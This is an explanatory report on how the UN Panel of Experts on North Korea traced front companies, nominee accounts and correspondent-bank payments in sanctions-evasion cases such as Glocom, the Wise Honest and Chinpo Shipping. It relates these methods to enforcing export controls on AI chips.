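# Financial investigations of front companies and cyber theft by UN sanctions panels, and what they suggest for AI computing

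## The UN's North Korea panel and the financial rules it monitored

The Panel of Experts on North Korea (the Panel) was a team of seven, later eight, specialists who reported to a committee of the United Nations Security Council from 2009 until April 2024. They investigated how North Korea evaded the sanctions the Council had imposed on it for building nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles, and published their findings. Much of their work concerned money, because North Korea needs foreign currency to buy parts and materials abroad. Few banks will knowingly serve it, so its agents earn and spend that currency through other people's companies and diplomats' bank accounts. More recently, they have also used stolen cryptocurrency.

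Since the Panel ended, eleven governments have continued part of its work outside the UN. Its record is also relevant to US export restrictions on the most advanced AI chips, the processors companies use to train and run AI models. Buyers excluded by those restrictions can try to hide their identity in similar ways, by using a company in a third country or an account in somebody else's name. How much the Panel's methods could help there depends on the powers it had and the rules it was checking.

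### The Committee and its experts

North Korea carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006. Five days later the UN Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1718 (*Security Council Condemns Nuclear Test by Democratic People's Republic of Korea*, 2006). The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it impose measures that bind every member state. It banned the supply of heavy weapons, nuclear and missile technology and luxury goods to North Korea, and ordered states to freeze the assets of people and companies behind the weapons programmes. It also set up the 1718 Committee, made up of all fifteen Council members, to run the sanctions. The committee asks governments what they have done to comply, examines alleged breaches and rules on exemptions. It also decides which people, companies and ships to designate, or put on the sanctions list, which makes them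 subject to the asset freeze. North Korea's ambassador rejected the resolution the day it was adopted and called its adoption "gangster-like".

The Committee had no investigators of its own. After North Korea's second nuclear test, in May 2009, the UN Security Council asked the Secretary-General in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1874 (2009)* (2009) to appoint up to seven experts for a year. Under the Committee's direction, they were to gather and analyse information on how states applied the sanctions, "in particular incidents of non-compliance", and recommend improvements. The Council renewed the mandate every year and allowed for an eighth expert from 2013. The experts' fields, listed on the Council's page about the Panel, include nuclear issues, missile technology, customs and export controls, air and sea transport, procurement, and finance.

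The Panel came to produce a midterm and a final report each year. The 2017 final report, issued as a *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2017), took a typical route. The eight experts sent it to the Committee on 30 January, and the Committee considered it on 16 February. The Panel addressed it to the Council the next day, and the Council published it, 326 pages with annexes, on 27 February. Committee members, including China and Russia, had therefore read it before the public did.

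The Panel could not compel anyone to cooperate. In 2009 the Council only urged states and other parties to do so, and its page on the mandate says that states "are encouraged" to answer requests and to invite the experts to visit. The Panel could not order a bank to hand over account records or enter a warehouse without permission. National police and customs services could, and the Panel depended on them to share what they had found. It also relied on companies and individuals who agreed to answer, and on material it could look up or buy. In 2016 the Council asked for more money for aerial imagery and for access to trade databases. A country's absence from a Panel report may therefore mean that nothing happened there, or that its government did not reply.

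With each round of sanctions, the Council asks states to report within a set number of days on the steps they have taken, but many have been slow to do so. The Panel counted 31 states that had reported in the eleven months after the 2013 resolution. After resolution 2270 of 2016, it counted 76 that had reported and 116 that had not. Seven years later, in the 1718 Committee's *Chair's statement* (2024), the chair was still reminding "a large number" of states to report. The chair called reporting an obligation, although the Council only "calls upon" states to do it in resolutions 1718 and 2321.

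### Companies, banks and hidden customers

Sanctions lists identify their targets by name, so the simplest way to evade them is to deal under another name. A front company does real business, such as importing machinery, while hiding whom it acts for. A shell company has little or no business of its own and is used to hold a bank account, a ship or a contract. The beneficial owner of either is the person who ultimately owns or controls it, even if the company register lists someone else.

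The annexes to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2321 (2016)* designate DCB Finance Limited as a front company for Daedong Credit Bank, a North Korean bank already under sanctions. The entry gives an address in an office building in Road Town, in the British Virgin Islands, and a second location in Dalian, China. The Council also listed Kim Chol Sam, an overseas representative of the bank who had helped manage transactions for DCB Finance and who, it believed, had "likely managed millions of dollars" in accounts with North Korean links. The company's name and Caribbean address gave little sign of a connection to North Korea. The entry describes no trade, so DCB Finance may have been closer to a shell than to a front, though official documents often use the two words loosely.

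Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks to establish who their customers are, and on whose behalf they act, before opening an account and for as long as it stays open. Bank staff collect registration papers and the identity documents of directors and owners, compare the names with sanctions lists, and watch whether payments fit the business the customer described. A company with a new name easily passes the sanctions-list check. The Council told the 1718 Committee to add new aliases and front companies to its list every twelve months, which leaves a newly registered company plenty of time to trade before its name appears.

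The checks weaken further when a payment crosses borders. Suppose a trading company in Dalian wants to pay a supplier in Singapore in dollars, but its local bank has no direct access to the American payment system. The local bank will then hold its own account, called a correspondent account, at a bank in New York. It deducts the money from the trading company's balance and instructs the New York bank to send the same sum from the correspondent account to the supplier's bank. The New York bank sees the trading company's name on the instruction, but its customer is the Dalian bank, and it has to trust that bank to have asked who is behind the company. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, wrote in *Imposition of Special Measure Against North Korea* that North Korean front companies had made payments this way, from banks in other countries through correspondent accounts in the United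 States and Europe.

### How the financial rules tightened

The Council built up its financial rules over eleven years, usually after a nuclear test. States must do what the Council "decides" they shall do, while the phrase "calls upon" marks a request.

The asset freeze of 2006 was binding from the start. States had to freeze funds and other economic resources on their territory that belonged, directly or indirectly, to designated persons or anyone acting for them, and had to stop people on their territory from making money available to them. A state could release money for food, rent, medicine or legal fees if it notified the Committee and the Committee did not object within five working days. In December 2022 the Council added a standing exemption for humanitarian aid. The freeze's weakness is that it depends on names. It legally covers an unlisted company that acts for a listed bank,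 but no one will freeze that company's account until somebody has shown the connection.

In 2009 the Council went beyond listing names and called upon states to prevent any financial service or transfer that "could contribute" to North Korea's weapons programmes. Four years later, after a third nuclear test, the Council's *Resolution 2094 (2013)* made this rule binding and extended it to bulk cash and any service that helped North Korea evade the sanctions. From then on, governments had to act against a payment for missile parts even if no one involved was on the list. The wording is broad but hard to apply, because the bank handling a payment seldom knows what the goods are for.

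The Council took longer to restrict relations between banks. The 2013 resolution only called upon states to stop North Korean banks from keeping correspondent accounts in their jurisdictions, and only where there were reasonable grounds to believe that the accounts could serve a prohibited activity. In 2016, paragraph 33 of resolution 2270 required states to end all correspondent relations with North Korean banks within ninety days, whatever the accounts were for, unless the Committee had approved them in advance. States also had to close the banks' branches and offices on their territory and dissolve any joint ventures between those banks and their own. The National Law Review reprinted the paragraph in *U.S. Treasury's 311 Action Against North Korea Intensifies Pressure on China*. In November 2016 the United States went further on its own with a final FinCEN rule that barred American institutions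 from keeping correspondent accounts for North Korean banks or on their behalf.

The order did not end the practice. In its report on the twelve months to February 2017, the Panel described North Korean banks that still had correspondent accounts and representative offices abroad, and concluded that the country's networks were "using greater ingenuity in accessing formal banking channels". Although the order was clear, several states had evidently not carried it out or did not know that it applied to a bank in their own territory.

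In Resolution 2321, of November 2016, the Council decided that states "shall take steps to limit" North Korea to one bank account for each embassy or consulate and one for each accredited diplomat or consular officer. This wording is weaker than a ban on second accounts, and each state checks only the banks in its own territory, so nobody counts the accounts across borders. The Council also required states to expel anyone they found to be working for a North Korean bank, to close their own banks' offices and accounts in North Korea within ninety days, and to prohibit public and private financial support for trade with the country. It allowed exceptions for humanitarian work and, in the case of the offices and accounts, for embassies in Pyongyang.

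The Council completed its rules on joint ventures last. A joint venture is useful to a sanctioned state because the foreign partner brings a respectable name and a bank account. The ban of early 2016 covered only ventures with banks. Resolution 2371, adopted in August 2017, banned new joint ventures with North Korean partners in every line of business. Resolution 2375, adopted that September, also required states to close existing ones, unless the Committee approved them. The Maritime and Port Authority of Singapore circulated both resolutions to shipowners in its *Shipping Circular No. 23 of 2017* (2017).

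### The end of the Panel and the team that followed it

The sanctions have no expiry date, but the Panel's mandate lasted about a year at a time. The Council had to vote every spring to renew it, and any of the five permanent members could veto the renewal. Russia had supported the sanctions in 2006, though its ambassador told the Council then that they should not go on indefinitely. In March 2024, the month in which the Panel published its last final report, Russia vetoed the renewal, and the mandate ran out on 30 April. The Committee and all the financial rules remained, but the Panel was no longer there to investigate whether anyone obeyed them.

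In October 2024 eleven states set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to fill the gap. Its members are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It is not a UN body. Its reports use information from the member governments, supplemented by private companies and open sources. The first report, in May 2025, covered unlawful military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. The second, in October 2025, covered cyber theft and North Korean IT workers who get jobs abroad by fraud.

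The MSMT's September 2026 report covered manual and factory labour. The Council had given states until the end of 2019 to send home North Koreans earning income on their territory. According to the MSMT states' accompanying joint statement, between 35,600 and 101,280 labourers are still abroad, nearly all in China and Russia, and they brought in between $450 million and $800 million in 2025. North Korea keeps 80 to 90 per cent of their wages. Some of the workers in Russia are there on student visas, which the MSMT states describe as a Russian government scheme to disguise them.

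The ranges are wide, and the upper figure for income is hard to reconcile with the other numbers published with the statement. At the stated average of $7,500 a year, even 30,000 workers in Russia would earn $225 million. The remaining $575 million would have to come from about 71,000 workers elsewhere, at about $8,000 each, but monthly wages in Russia are up to five times those in China, according to the same summary. The total may include income besides wages. If it doesn't, the true figure is probably nearer the lower end.

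The Council never authorised the MSMT, and North Korea's government regards it as illegal. The eleven states in the team do not claim to have the Council's authorisation, and they ask it to re-establish the Panel "in the same strength and structure" as before. But governments need no mandate to publish what they know about breaches, and in 2013 the Council itself called upon all states to supply such information. The more serious problem is that the MSMT has less standing than the Panel had. A Russian and a Chinese expert signed the Panel's final report of 2017 along with their six colleagues, but neither country takes part in the MSMT.

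## Front companies: showing who is behind a registered name

The Panel used company registers, letterheads, brochures, shipping papers and any bank records that governments agreed to share to show that an unlisted company acted for a listed bank or arms dealer. It usually looked for details that an unknown company had in common with a known one, then considered whether the match could be a coincidence.

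### What each link is worth

Directors are a good place to start because many company registers publish their names. One government told the Panel that Beijing New Technology Trading Company was a front for the Korea Mining Development Trading Corporation (KOMID), a North Korean arms dealer on the UN sanctions list. The Hong Kong register named Pei Minhao as a director. He also owned most of Beijing Chengxing, the declared shipper of military radios bound for Eritrea in 2016. A second director, Park Young Han, was the legal representative of a firm that had shipped machine tools towards Eritrea in a cargo intercepted in or before 2012. One shared director is weak evidence, since businesspeople often run several companies, but two directors who each lead to an intercepted cargo for the same country are much harder to explain as coincidence.

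Two records with the same name may refer to different people. Many Koreans share names, and spellings vary between Korean, Chinese and English papers. The Panel found the name Choe Chan Il at the Dandong office of a listed company, at a Dalian office with a name very like KOMID's, and at the embassy in Beijing, where he was first secretary. The name is uncommon and the Chinese characters matched exactly, but the Panel concluded only that they "could be the same person". It had stronger evidence on Kim Song Il, the director of a Hong Kong company called Greenpine International. US prosecutors had charged him with trying to buy night-vision goggles and other military goods, and his signature on the plea bargain was identical to the one on his Hong Kong registration papers.

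Shared addresses need more care as evidence. C4ADS (2019), a Washington research group that traces illicit networks, found Dandong Zhongrui Petrochemical's registered office in a building on Binjiang Middle Road in Dandong, on the North Korean border. Several companies under sanctions for supporting North Korea's weapons programmes used the same building. That is a good reason to look further, but unrelated companies can be tenants of the same office block. A shared offshore address is even weaker evidence, because offshore companies commonly give the address of the agent who registered them. DCB Finance, Daedong Credit Bank's company in the British Virgin Islands, shared its address with four front companies that moved money for a different North Korean bank, but the match may show only that both banks' helpers used the same agent.

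Telephone and fax numbers are usually better evidence, because somebody has to answer them. In August 2016 Egypt stopped the *Jie Shun*, a ship carrying about 30,000 rocket-propelled grenades under a load of iron ore. Zhang Qiao, a businessman, told the Panel that the ship's operator, K-Brothers Marine, was "separate from myself". But his company had registered K-Brothers, and the two firms had the same fax number. He had also arranged the ship's insurance and was its emergency contact.

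Even matching contact details can fail to settle who is behind a name. The Panel investigated a shipment of Scud missile parts to an Egyptian buyer whose exact name did not appear in Egypt's company register. The buyer's address and fax numbers were those of Arab International Optronics, a company majority-owned by a body under the Egyptian defence ministry. Egypt denied that the company was connected to the deal and replied that similar names did not make two companies identical. The passage the Panel quoted from this reply did not address the fax numbers.

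Website records can also reveal who is behind a front company. Whoever registers its domain name may do so through a real company, before thinking much about secrecy. A domain registration linked one of two Malaysian companies to Glocom, the radio brand in the case described below.

Nominee shareholders cause a different problem. A nominee holds shares in his own name for somebody else, so the register can be accurate and still not name the beneficial owner. The Panel often found a related arrangement in which a foreign national opened a bank account and a North Korean controlled it. For that reason, the Panel paid close attention in its 2018 report to signatories, the people authorized to give the bank instructions. In November 2013, two holders of Chinese passports opened accounts at a bank in Tunisia, and a North Korean, Nam Sok Chan, controlled both. Both account holders had given the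 North Korean embassy in Tripoli as their address. Nam had also been a signatory on an account in the name of North Korea's Foreign Trade Bank, which linked the Tunisian accounts to that bank in a way the account holders' names did not.

Invoices and cargo are useful evidence because a business needs some of the information in them to be right. A supplier, for example, must know where to send the bill. Shipping papers are easier to falsify than the cargo is to disguise. The *Jie Shun*'s papers described the grenades on board as parts for an underwater pump and gave the address of a hotel in Dalian as the shipper's.

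Several modest links can add up to a strong case if they are independent of one another. A shared office often comes with a shared telephone line, so those two matches may amount to a single piece of evidence. The links in Kim Song Il's case were of different kinds. Apart from the signature, his Beijing companies had moved into the former addresses of North Korean firms that had lost their licences. Customs data showed one of Kim's companies exporting boat engines and radar systems to Angola, where Green Pine, a sanctioned North Korean arms company, had supplied patrol boats until 2012. A shared landlord could explain the addresses but not the exports. The Panel concluded that Kim worked at Green Pine's direction.

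### Glocom, from the cargo to the principal

In July 2016 a government intercepted an air shipment from China to a company in Eritrea. The Panel inspected the 45 boxes and found high-frequency military radios, microphones that encrypt speech, antennas and camouflaged rucksacks. Some boxes carried the label "Glocom". The makers had stiffened the rucksacks with old cigarette packaging, which bore Korean script and the words "made in DPR Korea".

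This showed North Korean involvement in the goods but did not identify the seller. The air waybills named Beijing Chengxing as the shipper, but Chinese officials reported finding no matching shipment from the mainland in their cargo and customs records for June and July. The brand, Glocom (short for Global Communications Co), was a better lead. Its website advertised almost everything in the boxes. Glocom claimed to be present in more than ten countries and to have taken part in three arms fairs since 2006.

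Glocom said it was based in Malaysia, but it had no registration there and was not at the address it gave. Two registered Malaysian companies acted for it. Its website gave International Golden Services as the contact, and International Global Systems had registered the site. Anyone checking either company in the Malaysian register would have found an ordinary local firm.

The Panel traced Glocom from Malaysia to Pyongyang through an invoice that the company had sent to a supplier. The address on it belonged to Pan Systems Pyongyang, which had begun as the North Korean office of a Singaporean company called Pan Systems. One government had already imposed its own sanctions on the Pyongyang firm in March 2016. Glocom's director, Pyon Won Gun, was a North Korean who worked for Pan Systems Pyongyang. Glocom's company stamp included the letters "NKPY-PAN", which the Panel read as North Korea,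 Pyongyang and Pan Systems, and somebody had blurred or blacked out Korean characters in its catalogue. The invoice address, the shared member of staff and the packaging in the rucksacks are separate pieces of evidence that all point to Pyongyang, even if the letters on the stamp are a coincidence.

Bank records showed that Ryang Su Nyo, the director of Pan Systems Pyongyang, held dollar and euro accounts at Daedong Credit Bank in the names of Pan Systems and International Global Systems. The foreign names were useful even inside North Korea, where local companies were not allowed to open such accounts. From these accounts she paid more than twenty companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Most sold electronics, radio components and casings, and some were transport firms. The purchases went to Beijing or Dandong. Other payments went to helpers in China, Indonesia, Malaysia and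 the Middle East, some under code names. A few of the network's transfers passed through banks in New York.

Most of the components were on general sale and would not have alarmed a supplier. In one example the Panel gave, Glocom sold a radio for about $8,000 with accessories, while its five electronic cards were worth about $15 in total. The cards were only part of the cost of making it, but the margin was clearly large. Money came in from an account at a major Malaysian bank, from other North Korean companies and in cash. In February 2014 Malaysian police arrested Ryang and two colleagues on suspicion of trying to smuggle $450,000 out of the country. She said the money belonged to the North Korean embassy.

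The Panel's last step was to identify whom Pan Systems Pyongyang served. It reported that the Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's main intelligence agency, ran the company, but cited only "information obtained by the Panel". This is the most important claim in the case and the hardest for an outsider to check. There is better evidence that the company had ties to the arms trade. Two listed arms traders sent it money, KOMID between 2011 and 2015 and Hyoksin Trading Corporation between 2011 and 2013, though these transfers do not by themselves show that an intelligence agency ran the company.

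The role of the Singaporean parent company remained in dispute. Its director told the Panel that he had agreed to an unofficial Pyongyang office in the late 1990s and had known nothing of Ryang's activities for the past ten years. The Panel found that Ryang had visited Singapore seven times between 2014 and 2016 and had met him there. He said her trips were for medical reasons. He also said he hardly ever saw Kim Chang Hyok, the network's man in Malaysia, but the Panel had information that he made sure Kim attended the firm's annual staff dinner. This information makes the director's account less believable, but it does not prove that he knew about the radios.

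The Panel recommended that the Committee list Pan Systems Pyongyang. It also asked Malaysia whether the government would expel Kim and freeze the two companies' assets, but had received no answer when it finished its report.

### Why exposure seldom ends the business

Glocom's website went offline shortly after the Panel wrote to the Malaysian companies. In its final report of 2019, however, the Panel reported that Glocom's global operations were continuing despite what it had already published about them.

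The network did not depend on any one company. Asia Times found that a Glocom Int'l Limited had been registered in Hong Kong in May 2016, two months before the seizure, and described it as helping Pan Systems obtain electronics. In 2015, one of International Global Systems' accounts had passed to International Golden Services. Each such change requires some paperwork from the network and forces investigators to prove the connection again from the beginning.

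Corporate service providers register companies for clients, supply addresses and directors, and file annual returns. They deal with clients before any bank does, so they are well placed to notice suspicious ones. The Panel's 2018 report called them a key vulnerability and found that they had often unwittingly made evasion easier. Kim Chol Sam, Daedong Credit Bank's representative in Dalian, paid the Beijing office of a Hong Kong company to help set up several companies for him. The Panel had found a year earlier that he registered another, Hongdae International, by posing as a South Korean with a false address in Seoul, even though his North Korean passport number was on the form.

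Hong Kong comes up repeatedly in these cases. *Hong Kong records raise alarm* (2018), in the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, reported that several ships on UN and US blacklists had ties to front companies there. *North Korea Leverages Hong Kong Corporate Law, Conducts Cyberattacks, U.N. Panel Finds*, by the sanctions research firm Kharon, explained that a newly registered company could open a bank account after filing the necessary papers. Hong Kong had only recently begun to require companies to record their beneficial owners, according to a September 2019 review that Kharon cited by the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Stephanie Kleine-Ahlbrandt, a former member of the Panel, said that banks in Hong Kong had complained to her that the territory's liberal company law exposed them to risk.

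Hong Kong may appear so often in the Panel's cases partly because its company register is easy to search. The Panel found directors' names, home addresses and even signatures in it. A place that publishes less would produce fewer cases, even if it had just as many front companies. In the *Jie Shun* case, the Panel received no reply from the Marshall Islands, where Zhang Qiao had registered the ship's operator.

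The new companies need to look convincing only briefly. In its midterm report of August 2019, the Panel described a $3 million sale of coal to Enermax, a South Korean company. Enermax said it had bought Indonesian coal through a broker in Indonesia. The seller on the contract was Hong Kong Nova International Trade Company, which specialised in cigarette-making machinery. Enermax had never made a payment of this size, but it carried out no checks and could not identify the person who had signed for the seller. It told the Panel it had deleted the emails. Anyone who asked why a dealer in cigarette machines was selling coal would have had reason to stop the payment.

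Some front companies had a more elaborate cover story. In *The Curious Case of Marine Chain* (2019), VERTIC, a London organisation that studies how to verify arms agreements, retold a case from the Panel's reports. Marine Chain Platform was registered in Hong Kong in April 2018 and offered investors part-ownership of ships in return for digital tokens. A company that collects money from investors can explain payments from many strangers more easily than a trading company can.

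Once a company becomes known, its staff tend to reappear elsewhere. The Panel traced two former legal representatives of Green Pine in Beijing to new posts. One was chief executive of King Helong. The Korean reading of that company's Chinese name is Ku'mhaeryong, which the UN had already listed as an alias of Green Pine. The other headed the Beijing branch of Korea Unsong Trading, founded in January 2014, which opened an office in Shenyang in October 2016. China told the Panel that it knew of no relationship between these entities and Green Pine. Based on cases like these, the Panel urged governments to keep records on the directors of listed companies, since people are harder to replace than company names.

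### A real firm with a hidden client

Glocom existed only to sell North Korean radios. The term "front company" is harder to apply to a firm with a trade of its own, such as Dandong Hongxiang Industrial Development, a Chinese trading company that did business with North Korea. The Panel reported that Dandong Hongxiang also moved dollars for Korea Kwangson Banking Corporation through smaller front companies in the British Virgin Islands, the Seychelles and Hong Kong.

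Very little of this was secret. The Chinese register named the bank as one of the two major shareholders of an affiliate, Dandong Hongxiang Industrial Logistics, but it did not show what the trading company was doing from day to day. The UN did not add the bank to its sanctions list until March 2016, and much of the trade with North Korea was legal before then. A know-your-customer check would have found a real company with a plausible reason to pay foreign suppliers.

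The strongest evidence came from payments. According to a US court filing that the Panel cited, the bank guaranteed or financed the company's sales through a ledger arrangement from December 2009 until at least September 2015. In a ledger arrangement, two businesses keep a running account of what each owes the other. If Hongxiang pays a foreign supplier on the bank's behalf, it can deduct that sum from what it owes the bank, and no money has to cross the North Korean border. A bank in New York would see only a Chinese trader, or one of its offshore companies, paying for goods. To learn that the payment was for somebody else, an investigator needs the ledger, emails or a witness. The Panel had no power to obtain any of these, but US prosecutors did. However, their filing is the prosecution's case, not a court's verdict.

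Malaysia-Korea Partners (MKP), a construction group with projects in Africa, was a real joint venture with North Korea that advertised a "mix of Malaysian products and Korean labour and technology". In its 2018 report, the Panel linked MKP to the Reconnaissance General Bureau and to Mansudae, a North Korean construction group. MKP's loose network of foreign branches, helped by prominent local people, distanced the North Korean beneficiaries from the business on paper. MKP did construct buildings for its customers, but it concealed where the profits went.

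These cases suggest that investigating a mixed firm means identifying which payments it makes for somebody else, since most of its payments could be genuine. The freeze, however, applies to everything the firm owns once a government decides that it acts for a listed party, so a government may hesitate to use it against a large local employer. Registers and shared addresses will also be of little help, because the firm's name, owners and office are all real. As a partial solution, the Panel asked the Committee to confirm that a company providing banking services counts as a financial institution, so that the rules on North Korean banks would apply to it too.

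### Buying in disguise

A front company set up to earn money needs a lasting identity. Glocom needed a brand, a catalogue and a place at arms fairs so that customers could find it, and each of these left evidence for the Panel. A front company set up to buy goods may need a false name for only one order, and investigators often start from a part found where it should not be. Investigators looking for AI chips bought through intermediaries will usually start that way too.

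Debris from North Korea's February 2016 rocket launch contained British-made pressure transmitters, the same model found in the wreckage of a rocket launched in 2012. No company register would have shown who bought them, but the Panel could ask the manufacturer. The manufacturer's distributor in China had sold them to a company in Beijing, which resold them to another company. That company told the Panel that it had sold them in an electronics market and could not name the buyer. North Korea had used an intermediary in Taiwan for the earlier rocket, and closing that route did not stop it from getting the same part again.

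Each sale along this chain may have been honest, and the last seller may not have been a front, only a shop that kept no record of its customers. This makes purchases harder to trace than sales in one way, since there may be no front company to expose, but easier in another, since goods keep their serial numbers when they are resold.

Even a complete list of sellers may not show who bought the goods. The Panel traced a drone that had crashed on a South Korean island to a set of seven made by a Beijing company. Another Beijing company, RedChina Geosystem, had acquired all seven and said that a Mr Zhao had bought them to resell to a Mr Zhu. Mr Zhao denied any involvement and said that Mr Zhu had bought them directly from the company. The Panel asked China how the drone had reached North Korea but had received no reply when it published its report.

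## Correspondent banking: how payments exposed hidden senders

A front company can hide who controls it, but it still has to pay its suppliers, usually in dollars. Most dollar payments between companies outside the United States pass through banks in New York, which keep records. The Panel wrote in 2010 that North Korea used shell companies, cash couriers and barter to mask its dealings, but in most cases still needed the international financial system to complete them. The Singapore High Court quoted this passage in *Chinpo Shipping Co (Pte) Ltd v Public Prosecutor* (2017), its judgment on a ship agent that had sent North Korean money abroad for years.

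### One payment through four banks

Glocom's network used companies registered in Hong Kong to pay for goods. The UN Panel of Experts traced a series of these payments through several correspondent banks in New York.

The company fills in a transfer form at its Hong Kong bank with the supplier's name, account and bank, and perhaps an invoice number. The bank deducts $40,000 from the company's balance. Because the bank opened the account, it has the fullest file on the company of any bank in the chain, including know-your-customer papers, the names of the signatories and every other payment the company has made or received. But it does not know what the supplier is selling or where the goods will go unless it asks for the invoice and shipping papers.

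The Hong Kong bank then sends its correspondent in New York a message with the names of the payer and the payee, their account numbers and banks, and sometimes a line about the purpose. The New York bank compares the names with sanctions lists and debits the Hong Kong bank's account. It has no file on the trading company, but it handles payments for many of the Hong Kong bank's other customers, so it may notice that five unrelated companies are paying the same supplier.

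The supplier's bank in Singapore keeps its dollars at a different bank in New York. The first New York bank pays the second through Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve runs, or the privately run CHIPS, and passes on the payment details. The second bank adds $40,000 to the Singapore bank's account, and the Singapore bank credits the supplier. The Singapore bank knows the supplier well, but it knows the payer only as a name in a message. If both foreign banks use the same New York correspondent, that bank moves the money between two accounts on its own books.

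American rules require banks to keep the details of transfers of $3,000 or more for five years, even when they only pass the payment along. Until late 2009, a foreign bank could send the full details straight to the recipient's bank and ask a New York bank only to move money between the two. The message to New York had no place for the customers' names. SWIFT, whose network carries most of these messages, then introduced a version that includes the names.

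No bank in the chain has much reason to suspect the others' customers, and confidentiality rules limit what the banks can tell one another. Even with all four banks' files, an investigator might learn only that a signatory in Hong Kong buys radio parts from a firm in Singapore, and not that the signatory takes instructions from Pyongyang. That is why most of the Panel's payment cases began with evidence from outside the banks, such as a seized cargo. The Panel then used the payments to find out who else was involved.

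### How the records reached the Panel

The American government can subpoena the banks in New York and, since 2001, can also demand records from any foreign bank that keeps a correspondent account in the United States. The Panel had no such powers, so it saw bank records only when somebody chose to share them.

Zambia, one of the governments that helped, investigated the companies around Malaysia-Korea Partners (MKP), the construction group that the Panel had linked to North Korean intelligence. It shared documents on the dollar and local-currency accounts of GENCO, a North Korean builder connected with the same network. The Panel found cheque deposits followed by incoming transfers and then regular cheque withdrawals, with a high turnover. It had seen similar patterns in the accounts of an MKP hospital business and of Glocom. A legitimate builder with many subcontractors might show the same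 pattern, so it is a reason to ask more questions but proves little by itself.

A mismatch between the buyer and the payer is easier to interpret. In 2016 Dutch customs stopped four electricity generators bound for North Korea through China, the third such consignment that the same North Korean buyer had arranged. Four entities, most of them in the European Union, had paid for the three shipments, and the Panel reported that none had any apparent role in the export. The exporter could have noticed the mismatch by comparing its invoices with its bank statements. Companies sometimes pay each other's bills for honest reasons, but a seller can ask what the reason is.

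Accurate payment records can still omit the fact that would reveal a sanctions violation. In 2018 the Panel investigated an illegal transfer at sea of 57,623 barrels of fuel, worth about $5.7 million, for which American and Singaporean banks had handled the payments. The tanker that collected the fuel was already under UN sanctions and was broadcasting the identity of another ship, which was off West Africa for part of that time. The payments were for a real cargo, and checking the payer's name would not have uncovered the tanker's false identity.

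### The coal on the *Wise Honest*

Around 1 April 2018, Indonesia detained the *Wise Honest*, a ship carrying 25,500 tons of North Korean coal. It had one set of papers from Sierra Leone and another from North Korea, and its crew had switched off its tracking signal. Enermax's contract with Hong Kong Nova, the dealer in cigarette-making machinery, covered this coal and valued it at $2,990,000. Nova told the Panel that it "had no idea where the contract came from" or why its seal was on it. That may be true, since anyone can copy a seal, but either way the contract did not lead to the real seller.

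Hamid Ali, an Indonesian commodity trader, told the Panel that North Korean diplomats had introduced him to Jong Song Ho, the president of both a North Korean trading group and a North Korean bank. In January 2018 the two men discussed transferring the coal to another ship off Indonesia. Jong asked whether Ali could charter a non-Korean vessel for coal that he described as Russian. The service cost $760,000, and Jong had the money sent to Ali's account through a company called Huitong Minerals.

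Any bank that handled the transfer would have recorded an ordinary payment from a minerals company to a commodity trader. If the dollars went through a New York correspondent bank, as they usually do, that bank would have seen the same two names, neither of which suggests North Korea. Only Ali's account of the meetings connects the payment to Jong, and Ali had an interest in presenting himself as a go-between who had done what he was asked. A second broker, Eko Setyatmoko, received at least some of the money and did not reply to the Panel.

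The fee came to about $30 a ton on coal that the contract priced at about $117. Part of the fee may have covered hiring the second ship, but it still suggests that the sellers were willing to give up a good part of the price to hide where the coal came from. To get further, an investigator would need the account-opening papers of Huitong Minerals, which only its bank or the government with authority over that bank could supply.

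### Chinpo Shipping and the canal fees

In the Chinpo Shipping case, Singapore's prosecutors could work from the company's own bank forms and emails. Tan Cheng Hoe founded the company in 1970 as a ship agent, which arranges services and pays bills for ships calling at a port. From the late 1990s, one of its main clients was Ocean Maritime Management (OMM), a large North Korean ship operator.

OMM's customers paid their freight charges into Chinpo's account at the Bank of China. Chinpo took out the shipping costs, its own fees and the wages of OMM's staff in Singapore, and sent the rest wherever OMM told it to. Between 2 April 2009 and 3 July 2013, Chinpo made 605 payments abroad for OMM and other North Korean entities, totalling $40,138,840.87, according to the Singapore High Court. The payments averaged about $66,000, and Chinpo usually charged at least $50 for each.

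The bank forms named Chinpo as the payer. The trial judge found that Chinpo had also left ship names off the forms. When the Bank of China asked about an incoming payment for freight on the *Chong Chon Gang*, one of the ships OMM ran, OMM asked Chinpo to tell the bank that the ship was called the *South Hill 2*.

The *Chong Chon Gang* sailed to Cuba in 2013. On 8 July Chinpo sent $72,016.76 to C.B. Fenton, a shipping agent at the Panama Canal, for the ship's return passage. OMM had requested the payment by email without saying what it was for. Three days later the Panamanian authorities stopped the ship. Under 10,500 tonnes of sugar they found parts of surface-to-air missile systems, two MiG-21 aircraft and ammunition.

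Much in Chinpo's records did not fit a ship agent's business. One North Korean company had sent it $156,000 when it owed only $14,042.35. Tan's daughter, who helped run the company day to day, could not say what many of the payments were for, including transfers to private individuals. By 2012 OMM needed much less help with its ships, but the payments continued. In January 2013 Tan promised OMM he would keep helping with "inward/outward remittances", although Chinpo was losing about S$8,000 a month. Even without the emails, the Bank of China could have asked why a ship agent with fewer ships to look after was still sending money to so many different people.

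The trial court convicted Chinpo on both charges against it. It fined the company S$80,000 for the canal payment, under Singapore's regulations on North Korea, and S$100,000 for running a remittance business without a licence. On 12 May 2017 the Singapore High Court overturned the conviction for the canal payment and ordered a refund of the S$80,000.

The regulation prohibited transfers that "may reasonably be used to contribute" to North Korea's nuclear, missile and other programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The court agreed that the prosecution did not have to prove that Chinpo knew of any such use, but held that the contribution had to be direct, as when money pays for equipment used to make nuclear weapons. Chinpo had paid for a ship's passage, and the weapons on board were conventional. The prosecution's expert said that these weapons could help defend nuclear sites, but the judges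 answered that by this reasoning even food and toiletries would count. They also found that Chinpo had not known about the weapons, and that asking for the cargo manifest would not have revealed them, because it listed only sugar and spare bags.

This reading of the rule is narrow and debatable. The Security Council's phrase was "could contribute", which governments adopted because they seldom know what a payment will buy. But a court has to tell people in advance what they may not do, and the judges had reason to worry that a looser test would ban nearly all payments connected with North Korea.

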